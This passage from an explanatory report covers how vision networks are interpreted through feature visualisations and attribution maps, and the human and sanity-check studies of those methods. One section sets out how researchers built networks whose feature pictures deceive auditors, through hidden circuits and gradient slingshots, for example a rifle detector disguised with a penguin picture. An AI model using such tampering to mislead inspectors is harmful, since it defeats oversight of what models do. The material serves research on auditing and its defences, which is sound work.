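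Google published the code in July 2015, and artists took it up. As a research tool it was limited, because the images mix the responses of a whole layer. *Feature Visualization* returned to single channels and showed an image for every one in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier also called InceptionV1. The earliest layers produced edges, followed by textures, repeated patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus had seen much the same order in photographs and sketches:

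| Layer | What the strongest responses had in common |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and edges combined with colours |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, and printed text |
| 4 | Dogs' faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The network's design explains part of this order. In the copy of AlexNet that Mahendran and Vedaldi studied, a first-layer unit receives input from a square 11 pixels wide, a second-layer unit from one 51 pixels wide, and a fifth-layer unit from one 163 pixels wide. The whole image is 227 pixels wide, so a first-layer unit could not respond to a whole dog, however the network was trained. But the design does not determine which textures and objects appear, or that a network without a "face" class will develop a channel for faces.

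A single image can also give too narrow an impression of a channel. One GoogLeNet channel produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then made several images at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had a fur-like texture, which suggested that the channel responds to that texture. The photographs that activated the channel supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, used a similar search to find out which changes to an image a unit ignores. Rewarding differences can, however, force irrelevant details into the images. For another channel, it brought out cats, foxes and cars, so a single unit may not be the right thing to draw.

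Activation atlases, which Shan Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019, draw combinations of units instead. The researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each one, saved the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position. They used a program to place these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and made an image for each average. The atlas therefore covers combinations that occur in real photographs, and neighbouring cells show how one kind of object shades into another. The researchers also used it to find possible faults to test. From one comparison, they suspected that the network might link a baseball's stitching with great white sharks, and pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale did change the network's classification to "great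 white shark". But each cell shows only an average, so it can hide differences among the lists it contains.

### From the strongest image to a typical one

The methods of 2017 worked less well on later networks, often producing images filled with repeated fragments. MACO, a method from 2023, builds an image from waves, fixing each wave's strength at its usual level in photographs and adjusting only its position. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (late 2025) still used it to draw what groups of units that contributed to a prediction responded to.

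*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class, and for a hidden unit they are the image patches that activate it most.

Suppose a channel has activations of 9, 0, 8 and 5 at four positions in the new image, and of 1, 7, 0 and 2 in a reference photograph. VITAL pairs the values by rank, from highest to lowest, so the targets for the new image are 7, 0, 2 and 1. The squared differences are 4, 0, 36 and 16, with a mean of 14, and the program changes the pixels to reduce that mean. Most of the error comes from the second and third strongest responses, 8 and 5. A pattern can therefore appear once without adding much error, but repeating it across the image adds a lot unless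 real photographs repeat it too.

For hidden units, this creates the lawn-mower problem again, because anything common in the reference patches can appear in the image. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit. In one example, both an ear and the background strongly activated earlier channels, but only the ear contributed to the chosen unit.

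ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. VITAL's score is high partly because the method copies the activations of real photographs of the class. CLIP, a separate model, is a better test, and it recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also found that people rated VITAL's images as clearer. But the photographs give VITAL information about what the class looks like, so a clear image of a dog is weaker evidence about the network than one produced by the network's gradients alone.

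Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that looking for a single best image was the underlying mistake. A biased coin shows why. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet practically every real sequence has about 600 heads. The best-scoring image can be just as untypical of the images that activate a unit. Zhou and colleagues instead draw several images at random, with probabilities

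q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose 1% of images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0. With β at 0.5, the active images make up 11% of the draws, and with β at 1 they make up 60%. In both cases, common images remain more likely than rare ones with the same activation.

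In practice, p comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates how changes to that image would affect the activation, and nudges the process towards a higher activation. Zhou and colleagues applied this method, EnergyDPS, to features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features. On 100 features of the image model DINOv3, with activations at similar levels, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality and MACO scored 0.42. EnergyDPS is slower than direct optimisation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because it favours natural images, it may produce something that looks sensible when a feature really responds to something unnatural.

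The older approach is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applied activation maximisation to sparse-autoencoder features, with random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and total variation.

### The extreme of a response and its everyday use

Activation maximisation produces the image that scored best, under the chosen penalty, among those the search tried. That image doesn't show how a unit responds to other inputs. In the exclusive-or network from the start of this report, if inputs must lie between 0 and 1, both hidden units reach their maximum when both inputs are 1, so activation maximisation gives the same image for each. But when one input is 1 and the other is 0, the first unit is active and the second is off, and the network needs that difference to get the right answer.

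In large networks, the image that produces the strongest response can be very unlike anything the network normally receives. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied feature visualisation to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts activity in the human brain. For a face-selective region, the predicted response to their images was about four times the predicted response to a photograph of a face. The images reflected what neuroscientists know about several visual areas, but Bladon and Bent regarded them as exaggerated stimuli, not typical examples.

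The picture also doesn't show how later layers use the unit. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to writing on the side of a car. But when they covered parts of the photograph, they found that the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. An accurate picture of that channel would have shown the writing rather than the part of the car that most affected the answer.

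*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has a model write a one-sentence description of each feature, based on photographs that activate it strongly, photographs that activate it weakly, and images reconstructed after turning the feature down or up. To test the description, a model given only this sentence must predict which of two new images activates the feature more.

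## How far can pictures of features be trusted?

A picture of what a unit responds to should help people predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. As a guide, they had nine other images that strongly activated the channel and nine that weakly activated it. These were photographs in some trials and, in others, images the researchers had made with the optimisation method of Olah and colleagues.

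Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with optimised images. Without either, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When they were right, they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs and were confident more often. This surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs as a simple baseline.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of guide images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. With all 18 images, accuracy was 72% and 91%, so the extra photographs helped more than the extra optimised images. Experts did no better than lay people. It also made little difference whether the researchers chose channels at random or chose ones with especially clear pictures, which weakens the suspicion that published pictures look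 informative only because someone picked the best.

Borowski and colleagues defended using photographs in the test by arguing that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, though photographs may have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. They also made the test as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activations.

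### Predicting what a covered patch will do

Another supposed advantage of optimised images is that they can separate things that usually appear together in photographs, such as lawn mowers and grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square 90 pixels wide covered up. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

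The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions. Four groups had a guide, which was either optimised images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group had no guide. Accuracy was 67% with optimised images, 66% to 67% with the other guides and 60% with none. Only the condition without a guide differed significantly from the rest.

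People could reach 60% without a guide because some guesses work for almost any channel. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy in which the square covered the plainer area. People who saw the optimised images scored about four percentage points higher than these rules, which ignore the channel. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only one to six points better, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. But the experiment covered 18 channels in one network, and a square of fixed size cannot always isolate the part of a photograph that a channel responds to.

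### Larger networks and harder questions

Larger networks might be easier to read, because with more units, each could respond to fewer unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

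People scored about 80% on all nine networks when they had photographs as a guide. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for every network that had them. The researchers made none for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its optimised images more useful, but photographs were still better.

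The 80% gives too favourable an impression, because people had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly and little about the rest of its range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones. The strongly activating photograph now came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Yet accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and almost to the level of guessing when they had optimised images. The researchers checked whether the strongest photographs might form a separate group that the unit responds to for a different reason, but the activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak to suggest one.

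These scores depend on the assumption that a single unit is the right thing to draw. If a network spreads a feature over many units, a picture of one unit may be hard to use even when it is accurate.

### Building a network with false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature pictures had nothing to do with their normal behaviour. The trick works because the search for a picture starts from noise and never produces an image that resembles a photograph. A small classifier can therefore tell the search's images from photographs, and theirs did so with 99.5% accuracy.

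Suppose one unit responds to feathers with activation f and another responds to doughnuts with activation d. The classifier's output z is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image, and k is a large constant. Three more units then create the deception:

b = ReLU(d − k × z)
c = ReLU(f + k × z − k)
a = b + c

Let k be 100. For a photograph of a feather with f = 30 and d = 2, b is ReLU(−98) = 0 and c is 30. The new unit's activation a is therefore 30, and it behaves exactly like the feather unit. During the search, z is 0, so b equals d and c is ReLU(f − 100) = 0. The activation and its gradient come entirely from the doughnut unit, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

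Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, so that each class produced the picture of another class. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make the picture show the Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut unit with a fixed pattern.

A second method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than photographs do, so the researchers added units with biases so negative that no photograph activated them. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 channels then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

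An inspector who looked at the network's wiring could notice the added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed only the existing weights. They retrained the network so that, in the region the search passes through, the chosen unit's activation is close to

a(q) = C − (γ/2) × ‖t − q‖²

q is the current image, t is the picture the attacker wants, and C and γ are constants. The gradient is γ × (t − q), which points straight at the target from everywhere in the region. If the search moves by ε times the gradient, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. With εγ = 0.1, 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second term in the training penalises changes to the layer's activations on real photographs, so the unit still responds to them as it did before.

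The proof that this works covers only a plain search without random shifts or other adjustments. With those adjustments, the result on large networks was less exact. ResNet-50's picture for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and spotted coat of the Dalmatian in the target photograph and the green of its tennis ball, but not the photograph's layout. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Stronger manipulation reduced accuracy much further and brought the picture little closer to the target.

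Bareeva and colleagues also trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless, then altered the picture of its assault-rifle feature to show a penguin. The detector still recognised almost all other weapons. An auditor who relied on the picture alone would have had no reason to suspect a problem with rifles.

Sorting photographs by activation exposed the deception. The photographs that most strongly activated the manipulated feature still showed rifles, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. A photograph of a Dalmatian activated the wolf spider unit most strongly, but the next strongest photographs were consistent with those from before the manipulation. The defence works because the attack was designed to preserve responses to photographs. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can also change which photographs activate a feature most strongly, so sorting them is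 not a guaranteed defence.

### Pictures from networks nobody has tampered with

The false pictures were possible because optimised images and photographs took different routes through the network. Few networks contain a deliberate deception of this kind, but Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar difference in an unmodified GoogLeNet. They chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are relatively active for both images. They scaled it so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

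In the first two-thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. A photograph of a cat had no more in common there with an optimised image of a cat than with a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues suggested this might be why photographs had been the better guide in the experiments with people.

They also concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one optimisation method and ten last-layer units in a single network. The comparison also treated each image position separately, so part of the difference may come from the unusual layout of optimised images, which often repeat a pattern across the whole frame. Still, the check is easy to repeat, and anyone who proposes a new way of making pictures can use it to show an improvement.

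### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Better optimisation cannot remove every problem. Suppose someone knows exactly which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and how strong both activations are. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether this is enough to predict the unit's activation on other images. Two tiny networks with a single pixel x between 0 and 1 show the difficulty:

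u(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)
v(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

u and v both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their pictures are identical. But at x = 0.5, u is 0.1 and v is 0.9. The safest prediction from the pictures is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for both, and any other prediction is further off for one of them.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version. For any unit, and any method of predicting activations from its pictures, there is a unit with the same pictures for which the method is off on some input by at least half the distance between the lowest and highest activations. Always guessing the midpoint is never off by more than that. The result holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and even for functions that never fall as their inputs rise. The pictures are guaranteed to be enough to predict activations only in very simple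 cases, such as a constant function or a straight-line function of one input.

This worst-case result shows that a misleading twin exists for nearly every unit, but not that training tends to produce such twins. It is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, since pictures of units in real networks may be more reliable than in the worst case. Nobody knows how often they are, and a person looking at a picture cannot tell whether it is misleading. The proof also assumes that the pictures are the only evidence, whereas one measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish u from v.

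If simplicity makes the pictures reliable, people should find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found some evidence of this in 84 GoogLeNet units. People scored higher on units where the search changed direction less in its first few steps (a correlation of −0.36 between the size of the turns and people's scores). However, a measure of the whole path's straightness showed no relation to the scores, and the researchers called the evidence preliminary.

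### Hypotheses, second opinions and better pictures

Olah and colleagues, who supported feature visualisation, wrote in 2017 that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and presented it as one tool to combine with others. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommended using the pictures to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems gives a reason for this division that doesn't involve attackers. Researchers adjust the pixels to suit the unit, but they also adjust the method and keep the changes that make the pictures easier to understand. The essay compares this to trying many statistical analyses and keeping the one that gives a significant result. A clear picture is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned something clear, because researchers chose the method for producing clear pictures.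 Such a picture can still suggest what a unit responds to, which researchers can then test on new images.

Olah and colleagues also advised showing optimised images together with photographs. In the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, a guide of five photographs and four optimised images was no more useful than either kind alone. The stronger reason to combine them is that disagreement between the two can reveal a manipulated picture, as it did with the penguin.

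To improve the pictures, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) studied why the 2017 method failed on newer networks in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They made images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found much more fine detail in them than in ImageNet photographs, a problem they had not seen in older networks. Their method, MACO, therefore holds the strength of each wave fixed. It needs only two random alterations during the search, cropping and added noise, while Olah and colleagues had used about a dozen. But the essay's objection applies here too, because if a network uses fine patterns that people can barely see, a method that limits them will leave out part of what the unit responds to.

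Görgün and colleagues tested whether VITAL's pictures help people choose correctly by giving 42 people a multiple-choice test on nine randomly selected hidden units of ResNet50. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those from the 2017 method. They were less confident about hidden units than about classes, for which they chose the right answer every time with VITAL's images. The published results compare only optimised images, so they do not show whether VITAL's pictures are a better guide than plain photographs.

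## Which parts of the input did a decision depend on?

A picture of what activates a unit does not explain any particular decision. Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, score each part of an input by its estimated influence on a particular output. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap.

### Gradient maps

If a classifier's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is more complicated, but for tiny changes to a given photograph it behaves almost like a weighted sum, with the gradients as the weights. Simonyan and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient of the class score for each pixel's red, green and blue values, ignored the signs, and kept the largest of the three. In the resulting map, a bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would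 alter the score a lot.

The maps often picked out the object, although the network had learned only from labels, not objects' positions. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they had to extend each highlighted area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. With five guesses per photograph, their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from marked positions.

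Gradients can also make an important input look irrelevant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Dividing up the output

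Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this problem by dividing the output itself among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score, which they call relevance, and work backwards. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, and the total stays the same in every layer:

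output = total relevance in the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the pixels

This conservation rule does not settle how to share the relevance. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1. Scores of 3 and −2 add up to 1, but so do scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which share the output by the size of each contribution and count evidence against the answer as evidence for it. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed a formula for the relevance R that unit i receives from unit k:

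R(i from k) = R(k) × a(i)w(i,k) ÷ (sum of a(h)w(h,k) over every unit h that feeds k)

Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of the connection. The formula needs an adjustment when the sum is close to zero, because the shares would otherwise become very large.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, also divides up the output but uses only gradients. The user first chooses a baseline b, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and averages the gradients along the way. The score for input i is

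IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x(i) dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are usually enough. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

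The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, x(i) − b(i) is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero even if the decision depends on their being black.

Other methods also satisfy completeness but can give different scores. SHAP, for example, builds on Shapley values from game theory. These are calculated by switching the inputs from the baseline to their real values one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, while the Shapley values are both 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective, but argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations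 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supplies four sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues compared several methods on two small networks:

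f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks subtract the 1 at different stages but give the same output for every input. When x1 is 3 and x2 is 1, both output 1.

At this point, a small rise in x1 raises the output by the same amount, and a small rise in x2 lowers it by the same amount, so the gradients are 1 and −1. For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), the output stays at zero for the first half of the line from the baseline to the input, so the average gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying them by the input values of 3 and 1 gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

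The results of relevance propagation depend on the network's wiring. In f, the last unit receives 3 from x1's side and −1 from x2's side, and the formula leaves out the constant −1. These inputs sum to 2, so the scores are 3/2 and −1/2. In g, an earlier unit has already subtracted the 1, so the last unit receives 2 and −1. These sum to 1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

| Method | x1 in f | x2 in f | x1 in g | x2 in g |
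|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. It gives x2 a score of zero, although raising x2 lowers the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues considered it a defect that relevance propagation gives different scores for two networks with identical behaviour. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to show how the output depends on the input. But someone studying the internal computation might want the scores to differ, because the score of 2 matches the activation of a unit in g, and no unit in f has that activation.

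Attribution methods may agree because they share assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) showed formally that the usual axioms, including completeness, tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between two methods based on these axioms is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

### A coarser map from a deeper layer

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that works on the last convolutional layer, where activations still correspond to positions in the image. The method weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions. At each position, it then adds up the channels' weighted activations and replaces negative totals with zero.

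Suppose Grad-CAM gives two channels weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their activations are 4 and 5, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the position shows up on the map. Where the activations are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, and the position stays blank. In a common design, the layer containing these channels has 7 by 7 positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. The map is therefore blurry, but it differs from class to class. In experiments, Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

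### The horse tag and the letter R

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing their face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that a Fisher vector classifier relied on a similar shortcut to recognise pictures of horses. This older kind of classifier uses statistics of small image patches instead of a deep network. It recognised horses accurately, as did a deep network trained for the same task. Relevance propagation showed that the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag giving their source. Nobody had noticed the pattern among the 9,963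 pictures in the collection.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but barely affected the deep network, whose map covered the horse and rider. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program to group similar ones. For the older classifier's horse pictures, the program found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on horses and riders, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The grouping also revealed that the deep network used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. Many aeroplane pictures had plain blue strips at the edges, which had been added to make them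 square, and the network relied on these strips. Changing them strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when inspecting the maps by eye.

Medical images contain similar shortcuts. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021) describes a network that was meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but also used a large letter R, which marks the right side of the image. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on positive images from publications and websites and negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted the side markers, whose style differed between the two sources. Swapping the markers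 between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

Such markers help a network because they reveal where an X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the hospital system for over 99.9% of X-rays from two large American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone would therefore place a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

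In the horse and COVID-19 studies, researchers used the maps to identify what the networks might be relying on, then confirmed it by editing the images. Without such a test, a convincing map may reflect little of what the network learned.

### Maps from networks with random weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer to the input. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation did not change noticeably even when every weight was random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps to add fine detail. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that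 marks outlines without using a trained network.

After the researchers randomised many layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. But the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and their correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remains visible largely because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. For a handwritten digit on a black background, with a black baseline, this difference is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the map shows the digit whatever the weights are.

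In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake integrated-gradients maps from such a network for real explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the images and the task. If a digit is the only object in an image, maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The paper therefore tested networks trained to identify only one of the objects in an image, such as a digit shown with a shape. Both the gradient method and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.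 This version of the test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients, the correlation dropped to nearly zero once the last layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues got a similar result when they took the signs into account. The dispute is partly about whether to judge a map by its numbers or by what a person sees in it. Doctors and engineers usually look at the picture, so the visual resemblance is a practical problem even if the numbers have changed.

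*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to HiT, an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and found that randomising the weights greatly changed the maps. The paper concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. That overstates the result, because passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a program that used the weights to generate random noise would also pass.

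### Removing the marked pixels

Another way to check a map is to remove the pixels it marks as important and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may also fall because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

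Hooker and colleagues retrained a network each time they removed the pixels that a map marked as important. If the map had found the pixels that matter, the new network should do worse than one trained on photographs with random pixels missing. For maps made with gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, it did better, so these maps were worse than random choice at finding important pixels. The result held for photographs of birds and food as well as for ImageNet.

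Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random choice. Both apply an attribution method to 15 slightly noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad calculates how much they vary. Plain averaging did not help. The researchers could not explain the difference, but they noticed that the successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

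That observation points to a weakness in the test. When the removed pixels are scattered, their remaining neighbours still show roughly what was there, but removing a solid patch removes the neighbours too. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM's smooth maps did well on small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved their results to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), presented at a workshop in 2026, likewise found a persistent bias in the test linked to how blurry a map is.

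The test can also make a good map look bad. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, such as the bird-shaped hole left when a map marks a bird exactly. The retrained network is also not the one that produced the map, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. If the same information appears in two places, the original network may use one and the retrained network the other. The test is therefore better at measuring how much information a set of pixels holds than at showing what the original network used.

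### What complete and linear methods cannot establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on all complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A linear method here treats the parts of a sum separately. If the output is one function of the first input plus another function of the second, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole output.

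Suppose a model scores loan applications. On its scale, the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. Here are two possible ways for the score to depend on income:

p(x) = x
q(x) = 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both p and q are 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant, so any complete method must give income a score of 1 for both. But if the applicant's income rises to 1.1, p rises to 1.1 while q falls to 0.9, so you cannot tell from the score whether earning more would help. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises in models that add up the effects of many inputs.

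The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The methods do work for linear models, which don't meet it.

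Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. Let r be the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models where it raises the output, and s the lowest chance among all models where it lowers it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

r + s ≤ 1

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case no rule based on these scores beats guessing. The same limit applies to the question of whether the output depends on an input at all, such as whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray. In the exclusive-or network from the opening section, for example, integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero when the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), yet switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

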